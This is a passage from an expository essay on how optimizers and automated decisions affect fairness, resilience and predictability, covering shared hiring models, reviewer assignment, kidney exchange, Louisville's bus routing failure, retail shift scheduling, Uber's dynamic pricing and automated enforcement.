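These proofs assume that distance is the only burden and that every van can take every call. Neither assumption holds for a hospital rota, where nights are worse than mornings and not every doctor can operate. Still, the result suggests that an organization replacing a rota with an optimizer can be efficient and also divide the burden equally, as long as someone makes equal division an explicit goal.

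### Second chances for job applicants

When employers decide separately, a good applicant whom one wrongly rejects can try another. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 30 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent. If they all use the same screening model, the chance is 30 percent.

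Good applicants get through at an average of 3.5 of the five employers in both cases. With the shared model, 70 percent get through at all five and the rest at none. Greater accuracy may not make up for this. A shared model that wrongly rejected only 10 percent of good applicants would still shut out about 40 times as many of them as five independent employers who each rejected 30 percent.

Employers can lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own recruiter or a more accurate program that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

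An example with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. One of three applicants is excellent and the other two are ordinary. The program ranks the excellent one first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. A recruiter ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The table gives the chance that each firm hires her.

| How the firms rank applicants | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
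|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 uses the program, firm 2 a recruiter | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the program | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If both firms start with recruiters, firm 1 gains by switching to the program. Firm 2 then gains by switching too, but both end up worse off than when they started. When both use the program, they miss the excellent applicant whenever it ranks her last, which happens 15 percent of the time. With two recruiters, the first misses her 40 percent of the time. When that happens, the second independently assesses the remaining two applicants and misses her 30 percent of the time, so both miss her in 12 percent of cases.

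Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list must on average be better than the person second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. There is then always some program, more accurate than the recruiters, that each firm would choose even though both would do better if both used recruiters. The problem disappears if the program is accurate enough.

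Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. They find this reassuring, though a loss of up to half is still large. The proof assumes that each source is more likely than not to put any two applicants in the right order. If a source is systematically biased, the guarantee weakens and can fail completely. It also covers only the quality of the people hired, not the effect on an applicant who gets no job.

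### How often hiring models reject the same people

Employers may not avoid these problems by buying different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The paper examined 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

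Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 percent got none. Presumably, some of those applicants were poor fits whom careful human recruiters would all have rejected too. Kim and colleagues also mention a theoretical argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because firms fill about as many jobs and applicants with several offers can choose among them.

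The main difficulty in this research is separating shared mistakes from shared good judgement. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to do so with ten language models. They tested both the base version of each model, which has learned only to continue text, and the post-trained version, which its developer has trained further to follow instructions. For each invented vacancy, the models chose which of two invented applicants to call for interview. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that person less than half the time.

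The base models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants and the post-trained ones 17.3 percent. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment, since ten perfect judges who always chose the better of two applicants would exclude half of them. The post-trained models' choices depended more on how well applicants' skills, past jobs and degrees matched the vacancy, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the extra agreement between the models to this. Shared bias also grew, but much less.

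The clearest evidence of shared bias concerns age. The researchers changed only the graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles, so differences in qualifications can't explain the result. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of applicants whose dates suggested they were 45 or older, and 14.5 percent of those who seemed to be 35 or younger. In eight of the ten models, post-training had shifted choices against older people. An older applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may find a fairer one elsewhere, but that is less likely if most employers' models share the same bias.

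*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses people through online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics usually built a model from the game results of at least 50 current employees, although some employers shared a model. Applicants' results stayed on file for 330 days, so someone who played badly carried the same results into every application to these employers during that time.

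Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4 percent got none. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3 percent of the first group and 0.02 percent of the second would have been rejected for every job. The second group had only 522 people, but for every number of applications, the share of people rejected for every job was higher than independence would predict.

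Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which would lead even independent employers to agree about some of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

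The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers drew jobs from those that similar applicants had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

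### Reviewers who want a particular paper

A predictable optimizer is also easier to cheat. Large computer science conferences use software to decide who reviews which paper. It gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on information such as the reviewer's publications and which papers the reviewer has asked for, and finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who has promised to help a friend, or who wants to get a rival's paper rejected, can ask for that paper and be fairly sure of getting it.

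*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to make reviewer assignments less predictable. The organizers set a maximum probability for any pairing of reviewer and paper. The software calculates the probabilities that give the highest expected total similarity within that limit and uses them to draw the assignment at random. On data from past conferences, a limit of 50 percent kept more than 90 percent of the highest possible total similarity.

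This method lowers the average score only slightly when several people could review a paper well. If Ann scores 0.9 for a paper and Bob scores 0.8, choosing each of them half the time gives an average of 0.85, or 94 percent of Ann's score. If the next best reviewer scores 0.3 instead, the average falls to 0.6, so the loss is largest for papers on subjects that few people understand. In both cases, Ann gets the paper only half the time, even if she raises her score.

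A 50 percent chance may still tempt a dishonest reviewer, and a group trading favours over many papers would succeed with some of them. Organizers can lower the limit, but this makes the matches worse. The similarity score is only a proxy for review quality, though, so losing a tenth of it doesn't necessarily make the reviews a tenth worse.

### What researchers learn when decisions differ

Differences between decision-makers can show whether their decisions do any good. Suppose two council officers decide on emergency grants, and each application goes to whichever officer is free, so their applicants should be similar on average. One officer approves 60 percent of applications and the other 40 percent. A year later, 52 percent of the first officer's applicants have stable housing, compared with 50 percent of the second's.

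For every 100 applicants, 20 more got a grant with the generous officer than would have with the strict one, and two more have stable housing. So the grant seems to have raised those 20 people's chances of stable housing by 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the officers affect housing only through the grants, and that the generous officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. Economists use the same method to study prison sentences, because many courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are harsher than others.

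Suppose the council replaces both officers with a formula. Applicants with the same details now get the same answer, so the people who receive grants differ from those who don't in the ways the formula measures. A simple comparison between the two groups can't separate the effect of the grant from the effect of those differences. Researchers can still compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, but they learn little from this about people in much greater need.

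The council also loses a way to correct its formula. If the highest scorers always get help, the records never show what happens to high scorers who don't. The biased records behind the UK's liver score are a milder case of the same problem. (An organization can keep some random decisions on purpose to avoid it.)

Software makes it easier to compare many decisions about the same people. Bommasani and colleagues tested 495 pymetrics models on the same 939 people, and nobody could have done that with 495 human recruiters while keeping them from influencing one another. But the test showed only what each model would have decided. To find out whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, an employer would have had to hire them.

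### Whether chance is fair

The variation that taught the researchers something also harmed some of the grant applicants. For one in five applicants, the decision depended on which officer was free. This is a serious objection to preserving variation between decision-makers, since people with equal claims should presumably get equal treatment. The unlucky applicants never agreed to take part in a lottery and probably don't know that they did. The strict officer may also be strict mainly with certain kinds of people, in which case the variation isn't random.

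An open lottery answers part of this objection, because everyone with the same claim has the same chance and can know what that chance is. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that allocating scarce resources fairly often requires randomness. They propose random procedures that take better account of everyone's claims. Under a strict ranking, a person whose claim is slightly weaker than the last winner's gets nothing, however often she applies.

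The argument for a lottery is strongest when scores are close and uncertain. If ten flats go to the ten people with the highest risk scores, someone with 51 points may get a home while someone with 50 does not, even though the model could easily be wrong by ten points. Officials who draw lots between them acknowledge that nobody knows whose need is greater.

The case for a lottery is much weaker when the differences between people are large and real. Suppose one person has a 90 percent chance of dying without a flat, another has a 10 percent chance, and a flat would remove the danger for either. Giving it to the first person saves 0.9 lives on average. A lottery weighted nine to one in her favour saves 0.82. The lottery gives the second person a chance that reflects his claim, but it exposes her to a much greater risk. Many people would reasonably refuse to run it.

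Lotteries also protect people less reliably than rotation does. If five equally deserving people compete for one place a month, rotation gives each a place within five months. With a fresh draw among all five every month, each has about a 7 percent chance of waiting more than a year. For patients with rarer conditions, the UK liver scheme combines a draw with waiting time.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

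When an optimizer has several equally good answers, choosing among them by lottery doesn't make the result worse, and kidney exchange often produces such ties. Many patients have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but isn't compatible with them. Exchange programmes look for swaps between these patient-donor pairs, in which each donor gives to the patient in another pair. Some swaps involve three pairs, and a donor with no patient of their own can start a longer chain. Software searches for the arrangement with the most transplants.

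Suppose Maria's pair could swap with either Tom's or Jean's, and no other swap is possible. Both options give two transplants, so they score the same on the objective. The software still has to pick one, and its choice may depend on something as trivial as the order in which someone entered the names. If it always picks Tom, Jean has no chance of a swap, even though giving her an equal chance wouldn't reduce the number of transplants.

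In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) tested three ways of choosing among transplant arrangements. The first accepted the answer from ordinary optimization software. The second shuffled the order of the inputs before running the software. The third calculated a lottery over the best arrangements, with odds set to make the lowest chance of a transplant as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They used 25 sets of 200 pairs and ten unattached donors, drawn from an American exchange programme's records.

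The ordinary software almost never chose some of the pairs. The calculated lottery gave those pairs about a one-in-five chance without reducing the number of transplants. Shuffling did nearly as well, though the calculated lottery moved a further 2.7 percent of the total chances from the luckier pairs to the less lucky ones. The study shows that an optimizer can be accidentally unfair because of the order of its input, and that a small change can remove most of the unfairness. It doesn't show an old rule beating a new one, because shuffling was a deliberate addition to the optimizer.

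The calculated lottery's advantage over shuffling nearly disappeared when Chang and colleagues simulated a programme in which a new group arrived every month and unmatched pairs stayed on. With two-way swaps only, matched patients had waited an average of 3.71 months under the ordinary software, 3.53 with shuffling and 3.52 with the lottery. All three methods matched about 1,243 people. Shuffling gave unmatched pairs a new place in the order every month, so nobody stayed at the bottom of the list for long.

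Helping everyone who could take part sometimes means fewer transplants. If a patient's only possible swap would break up a three-way exchange, including her reduces the number of people who get a kidney in that round. Chang and colleagues prove that when two-way and three-way swaps are allowed, a programme can include any patient who has a possible swap by giving up at most three transplants. In about half of their 25 sets, a programme could give every such patient some chance by accepting arrangements at most one transplant short of the maximum.

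## Spare capacity and predictability in bus routes, work shifts and pay

A quarter of an hour between two school runs lets a late bus catch up, which protects passengers from delays. To most managers this idle time looks like a defect, because the bus carries nobody while its driver is still paid. Fixed routes, hours and rates of pay also help people by letting them plan their lives. Organizations seldom write down the benefits of slack or predictability when they draw up a timetable.

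### How a small delay grows

Suppose a school bus makes three runs each morning, and each takes 10 minutes longer than planned. If the timetable leaves 15 minutes between runs, each run finishes 10 minutes late but the next one starts on time. If it leaves only 2 minutes, the second run starts 8 minutes late and finishes 18 minutes late. The third starts 16 minutes late, and its passengers reach school 26 minutes late.

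On a day without delays, the driver with the longer gaps is idle for an extra 26 minutes. In a fleet of 500 buses, that comes to more than 200 hours every morning. An optimizer that plans with a single travel time for each run counts all of this time as waste, because no bus is ever late in its calculations. It can shorten the gaps, cover the same schools with fewer buses, and report a gain with no drawbacks.

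A planner can avoid this by giving the optimizer a range of travel times. Suppose each run has a one-in-five chance of taking 10 minutes longer than planned and otherwise takes the planned time. With 2-minute gaps, the third run starts late on 36 percent of mornings. Its average delay is under 3 minutes, so a planner who looks only at averages might accept the 2-minute gaps. With 10-minute gaps, the third run never starts late, so the last 5 minutes of a 15-minute gap are wasted.

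*Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a more general danger, using a theory Carlson and Doyle proposed in 1999. They model a forest as a grid of squares, each with or without a tree. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. If a forester plants at random, denser planting leaves more trees after a fire until the trees connect across the whole forest, after which one spark can burn most of them. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can plant much more densely by putting most of the firebreaks there. On a 32-by-32 grid, this planning left trees on more than 90 percent of the squares after an average fire.

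To see the drawback, suppose a smaller forest has 160 trees in a row, nine firebreaks divide them into ten blocks, and 95 percent of sparks land in the eastern half. The best plan has eight blocks of 10 trees in the east and two blocks of 40 in the west.

| Firebreaks | Average loss with the expected sparks | Average loss if sparks become equally common in both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 16 trees | 16 trees |
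| Placed for the expected sparks | 11.5 trees | 25 trees |

The tuned forest does better as long as sparks follow their old pattern, but much worse if the pattern changes. It is also sensitive to mistakes, since one tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire cross it. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly address such problems by accepting somewhat less than the highest possible yield.

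They say the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system." *Re-inventing Willis* criticizes the theory's explanation of why many systems have a few enormous failures and many small ones. It argues that a later version of the model produces this pattern only by assuming similar patterns elsewhere. That criticism doesn't affect the trade-off in the table.

### The first day of school in Louisville

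On August 9, 2023, the public schools of Louisville, Kentucky, opened for the year with new bus routes from the company AlphaRoute. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district then closed its schools. Younger pupils missed six school days and high school pupils missed seven, based on the planned return dates in WDRB (2023).

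The district hired Prismatic Services, a consultancy, to find out what had gone wrong. According to its report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, the district's stated objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In AlphaRoute's notes, this became reducing the number of buses and moving start times. Ride length remained only as a limit, which was looser than the district's old target of 60 minutes. AlphaRoute allowed 70 minutes, or 90 for pupils at magnet schools, which draw children from across the district.

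AlphaRoute also cut the time the plan allowed for ordinary events.

| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Each pupil getting on or off | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Waiting at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arriving before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arriving before the afternoon bell | 15–20 minutes, ideally | 0 minutes |

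On a run with 12 stops and 50 pupils, the first two changes cut the time allowed for picking everyone up from about 20 minutes to 10. If the district's figures were right, a bus would fall 10 minutes behind on every such run. Nobody seems to have known whether they were right, and the district's representative had put question marks after several of them. Arriving 5 minutes before the bell also leaves no time to eat for children who rely on breakfast in the cafeteria.

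The new plan gave each bus more chances to fall behind. Drivers were used to two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served a school for very young children. By January 2024 most buses made three runs in the morning, and 57 percent made at least four in the afternoon.

Satellite tracking data from the first morning fit the example of the three runs. The share of recorded arrivals that came after the bell was 45 percent at schools that started at 7:40, 74 percent at those that started at 8:40, and more than 80 percent at those that started at 9:40. Prismatic Services warns that the tracking system probably recorded some buses as late when they weren't. The first day of term also has its own problems, so the pattern can't show how much of the delay came from tight allowances.

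Some of the failure had nothing to do with slack. The routes largely left out two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 pupils who had kept their places at their old schools when boundaries changed. AlphaRoute blamed the lateness on some 5,000 stops that the district added after receiving the routes. But Prismatic Services' estimates of the extra stops needed to fix various faults in the plan add up to about 5,000.

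### What the old bus routes had made easy

In Louisville, the afternoon bus route had usually been the morning route in reverse, so a family had one bus and one stop to remember, and a driver had one set of streets to learn. AlphaRoute believed that dropping this rule would reduce the number of buses by about 10 percent. Prismatic Services estimates that at least 80 percent of the new routes broke the rule.

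A child could now have a different driver and stop in the afternoon than in the morning. Drivers' instructions grew from about 12 pages to more than 30, and some drivers had to work in areas they didn't know. The change also made mistakes harder to fix, because a coordinator who added a missing child to a morning run had no easy way to find out which colleague handled that child's run home. AlphaRoute expected the new arrangement to reduce mileage, but the buses drove 45 percent further in December 2023 than in December 2022. Some of that increase may have come from pupils who kept their old schools.

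The district's normal calendar had slack too. Staff usually finished the routes by early July and spent the rest of the month correcting them. AlphaRoute's final routes arrived on July 17, and the coordinators worked 35 days in a row to fix them. AlphaRoute told Louisville Public Media (2024) that it had delivered a final product in May and that the district asked for a completely new one in June. The lead reviewer replied that the May files were incomplete and that the company had sent them only so staff could look at the stop locations.

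The transport department could have warned the planners about much of this, but district leaders largely kept it out of the planning. Its director asked to join and was refused. Coordinators knew which neighbouring schools would block each other's traffic if they opened at the same time. Once coordinators and school principals saw the routes, they warned of problems, as did a representative of the drivers' union. Several days before term began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one principal pointed out that some buses weren't due until more than an hour after school ended, the central office essentially told the principal to wait and see.

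Drivers could also have told the planners how many children rode the bus. About 62,700 pupils were eligible, but drivers counted only about 51,100 on a typical morning that December, and a state count for the previous year was similar. The plan reserved a seat for every eligible pupil, so it kept many empty seats that the district didn't need while cutting the spare minutes that would have kept the buses on time.

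### How far the driver shortage was to blame

The district was seriously short of drivers. It had ended the previous school year with 731 routes, and its staff expected to have about 550 drivers in August. A new school choice plan that began on the same day needed another 100 to 125 routes. The district could not have kept its old routes, which had also been unreliable. In a survey, 77 percent of principals said that before the change, some buses were typically missing at the end of the school day. By December 2023 the figure was 95 percent.

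But a shortage of drivers doesn't explain why the plan left out schools or halved the time for each stop. Anne Arundel County in Maryland carries about as many eligible pupils as Louisville over a larger area with 519 buses. It has three start times, while Louisville had three main ones and six minor ones. It also counts how many pupils actually ride, so it assigns more pupils to a bus than there are seats. This suggests that 550 drivers might have been enough for a better plan, although the two districts may have very different roads and schools.

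Better planning might also have eased the shortage itself. In Prismatic Services' *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2024), a presentation to state legislators, the reviewers said that the district's recruitment did not routinely anticipate its needs. They also said that its schedule had left no room for testing or for acting on feedback. (A staged rollout would have limited the damage.)

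The district had agreed to pay AlphaRoute $858,167 since 2021. The superintendent said $265,000 of this was for the new routes, and he took the blame for carrying out the plan badly, according to Spectrum News 13 (2023). The review cost a further $224,913, WHAS11 reports. The district later stopped busing pupils to magnet schools, so some families lost the service altogether. Senior managers objected to how the lead reviewer had presented her findings but accepted nearly all her recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

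### Start times in Boston

Boston's plan for new school start times, announced in December 2017, failed for almost the opposite reason. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built an optimizer to choose a start time for every school in the city. The district wanted older pupils to start later, because teenagers need more sleep in the morning, and younger ones to get home before late afternoon. It also wanted to spend less on buses, and on paper the plan met all three goals.

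The plan would have changed the hours of most schools, with some elementary schools opening at around 7:15. Parents had arranged jobs, childcare and lessons around the existing times, and many were furious. The district dropped the plan within weeks, before it took effect.

People had built their lives around the old school start times, so any large change would disrupt them, however good the new times were. This was true even though the old times had not been carefully designed and, supporters of the plan argued, favoured white and better-off families. An objective that scores each timetable without comparing it to the current one leaves this disruption out. A planner can account for it by limiting how many schools' start times may change and by how much. AlphaRoute asked Louisville's school district about such limits, and the district replied that every school's time could change, ideally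 by no more than an hour.

A limit of this kind also preserves any unfairness in the old timetable. A family whose school has always had bad hours gains nothing from stability and may reasonably prefer the upheaval.

### Shifts that follow the customers

Louisville's plan allowed buses to collect children up to 40 minutes after school ended, and school staff had to look after them until then. The plan saved bus time partly by using staff time, which wasn't part of its objective. Many shops save money in a similar way when they fit shifts to the number of customers they expect.

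Suppose a shop employs five people for 20 hours a week each. In a quiet week it needs 80 hours of work instead of 100. With fixed shifts, the shop pays for 20 hours it doesn't need. With demand-based scheduling, it cuts each person's shifts by four hours, so they lose a fifth of their pay for the week while their rent stays the same. The staff now bear the risk of a quiet week instead of the shop. They also have to keep other hours free in case the shop calls them in, which makes it hard to take a second job or book childcare.

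Saravanan Kesavan, Susan Lambert, Joan Williams and Pradeep Pendem tested an alternative in 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap in San Francisco and Chicago for nine months in 2015 and 2016. They randomly chose 19 stores to adopt five new practices, and the others carried on as before. The practices included keeping shifts more consistent from day to day and week to week, guaranteeing some workers a minimum number of hours, and letting staff swap shifts through an app.

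Sales rose by 3.3 percent and hours of labour fell by 1.8 percent compared with the other stores, so productivity rose by 5.1 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The researchers attribute this to employees working harder and being late less often. An earlier report on the experiment, *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), put the rise in median sales at 7 percent. Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* reports extra revenue of $2.9 million in the 19 stores over 35 weeks, or about $4,400 per store per week. It adds that a larger share of visitors bought something and that they spent more.

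So the stores gained from giving up some flexibility. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, stable hours and sales behaved like tasks that help each other, so neglecting one also reduced the other. If this is generally true, shops that adjust hours to every change in demand are failing at their own objective. The researchers make a similar point about thin staffing in an extract from their own account, MR Magazine's *Research*, noting that more than a decade of studies has found shops understaffed at their busiest hours. A shop's accounts show the wages it pays for idle hours but not the sales it misses.

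The experiment covered one chain, with only nine stores for comparison, and tested the practices together, so it can't show whether stable hours, guaranteed hours or shift swapping mattered most. Some shops also have demand that swings from day to day. UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that the researchers asked whether the market was the true cause of changing schedules. If a head office causes some of the changes itself, for instance by moving a delivery at short notice, it could give staff steadier hours without losing sales.

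### What a fixed commission told Uber drivers

Uber passengers get cars quickly because spare drivers are waiting nearby, and Uber doesn't pay them for waiting. For years, though, a simple rule determined what drivers earned for each trip. When Uber started in the UK, it set fares by distance and time and kept 20 percent, which it later raised to 25.

When Uber took a fixed 25% commission, a driver could predict and check his pay. If a passenger paid £20, the driver got £15, and his weekly report showed the fare. If Uber raised its prices, he received three-quarters of the increase. After a few months he could estimate what he would earn from an airport trip or a Friday evening. Uber probably chose a fixed commission because it was an easy way to charge for the app, not because it made drivers' pay easy to predict and check.

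In February 2023 Uber began introducing dynamic pricing, starting in London. Its software now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, using the locations, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors the company hasn't disclosed. Uber removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly reports and forbade drivers to ask passengers what they had paid, so drivers could no longer check what share of the fare they received.

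*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers could get their records because UK data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, helped them share the records with the researchers.

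Drivers' average pay fell about 14 percent, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. These figures count all the time a driver was available for work. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to or with a passenger, and by that measure pay fell about 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between trips. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

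Dynamic pricing may not have caused the longer waits. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues say their study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their sample may also overrepresent dissatisfied drivers, since taking part required some effort.

### Uber's share and the case for dynamic pricing

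Uber's share of each fare is more direct evidence about the pricing. The average share stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber sometimes took more than half. On other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. A few very low shares like these can pull the average below the median. If Uber takes 35, 30, 29, 29 and 2 percent of five fares, the average is 25 and the median is 29.

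Uber also tended to take a larger share of the more expensive fares, so it could earn more without raising its average percentage. If one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30, taking 25 percent of each fare gives Uber £10 in total. If it instead takes 10 percent of the smaller fare and 40 percent of the larger, the average is still 25 percent but Uber gets £13. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 per hour of driving before the change to £11.70 after it. Prices in general rose steeply over those years, which may account for part of the increase.

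Binns and colleagues quote press coverage in which an Uber spokesman said that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The study's average supports him. But drivers can't learn from an average what share Uber took on a particular trip, or that it was taking more from the best-paid trips. In December 2024 Uber began to show drivers its average share for each week, though not its share for each trip.

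Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict pay. They trained a statistical model on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and the time of day, and scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, when the new pricing began, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Pay still followed patterns, but what drivers had learned under the old pricing no longer helped them predict it. They could perhaps learn the new patterns if Uber left the pricing alone for long enough, although a single driver has far less data than the researchers had.

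There is a good economic case for letting prices and pay vary. Suppose a passenger will pay at most £8 for a trip to a quiet suburb, and no driver will go there for less than £9 because he would have to return without a passenger. Under a fixed commission, the trip doesn't happen. With dynamic pricing, Uber can pay the driver £9 and make up the loss on another trip whose passenger will pay more. Raising pay when a place is short of drivers can also bring more of them there. The trips on which Uber lost money show that it sometimes pays drivers more than the fare.

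However, the same freedom lets the company look for the lowest pay each driver will accept. Uber's chief executive has described its aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", partly by using drivers' preferences and behaviour. Whether drivers gain depends on how the company divides the extra money, and a driver who can't see the fare is in a weak position to bargain for a share.

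Pay can vary without being secret. Binns and colleagues mention a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. That disclosure would let a driver check Uber's share again, but he still wouldn't know on Monday what he was likely to earn by Friday.

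## Work done by hand, its cost per case and the power to refuse

Uber's software can set a separate fare and rate of pay for every trip because each calculation costs almost nothing. A taxi office doing this by hand would have needed a clerk for every few cars, so it would probably have settled for a fixed commission. Costs like this limit much of what companies and officials do to people. Automation can remove the limit without anyone changing a law or policy. It can also remove the employees who did the work, some of whom would have noticed a mistake or refused to carry out a bad instruction.

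### How cost limits a power

Suppose a benefits office finds 10,000 people whose declared income doesn't match their tax records. In 1,000 of these cases the mismatch is large, and there is a 70 percent chance that the person owes £1,000. In the other 9,000 the chance is 10 percent. Checking a case takes an officer a day and costs the office £200. Checking one of the stronger cases brings in £700 on average, so it is worth doing. Checking a weaker one brings in only £100, so the office leaves it alone, although the law would let it check everybody.

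The office then buys software that does the same check, equally well, for £2.

| Cost of a check | People checked | Real debts found | People checked who owe nothing | Net gain to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | £500,000 |
| £2 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 8,400 | £1,580,000 |

The office's gain more than triples, and it finds more than twice as many real debts. But 28 times as many people now have to answer questions about money they don't owe, and the office's accounts don't include their time or worry. The harm to each person depends on whether a check means one polite letter or a debt collector.

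Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such costs latent structural constraints. They are by-products of the current state of technology, which makes some activities too laborious to do often, whereas a fence is an explicit constraint, built to keep people out. One of Surden's examples is American court records, which were public and sometimes contained social security numbers and financial details. To find these details, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did. Once courts put searchable documents online, the same search became easy.

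Surden builds on a legal theory in which one person's right consists of other people's duty not to do something. If a cost reliably stops others from doing it, people have something that works like a right, although no statute mentions it. Legislators seldom notice such protections because nobody complains while they work. The protections can also vanish suddenly, because a cost that prevented nearly all of the conduct prevents none of it once the cost is gone. In 2007, Surden described cost as preventing the secret sequencing of someone's DNA. The price of sequencing a whole human genome has since fallen from millions of dollars to less than $1,000.

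This lets people who want a new privacy law argue that it would continue a protection they already had. But Surden doesn't think legislators should restore every lost barrier. The difficulty of searching records also stopped people with harmless or useful purposes, such as a historian looking for a family's lawsuits, and a law can restrict only the harmful uses.

Some engineers slow systems down on purpose. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle discuss the American stock exchange IEX, which passes orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The 350-microsecond delay makes no difference to an ordinary investor but stops the fastest traders from exploiting prices that are slightly out of date. Phone passcodes work similarly. If a phone takes 80 milliseconds to test a code, its owner won't notice, but a thief who tries all one million six-digit codes needs up to 22 hours.

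### One speed limit and 52 programs

The effect of traffic law depends heavily on how much work it takes to enforce. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote most laws assuming that enforcement would take a lot of work. A police officer with a speed gun waits by the road, ignores drivers only slightly over the limit, and has to stop and talk to each of the others. A red-light camera system can photograph a car, look up its owner and post the ticket without an officer there to wait, overlook minor violations or stop the driver.

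In 2013, four researchers, including Hartzog and Conti, recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the speed limit, according to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. All the programs used the same speeds and limits, but some issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues report that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in that hour. The route had at most two police cars on any given day.

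Much of the difference came from how the programmers counted offences. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that they had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of them was one. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for half a minute has committed either one offence or thirty. The law doesn't specify which, but this rarely matters when officers enforce it, because an officer's speed gun usually catches a driver only once.

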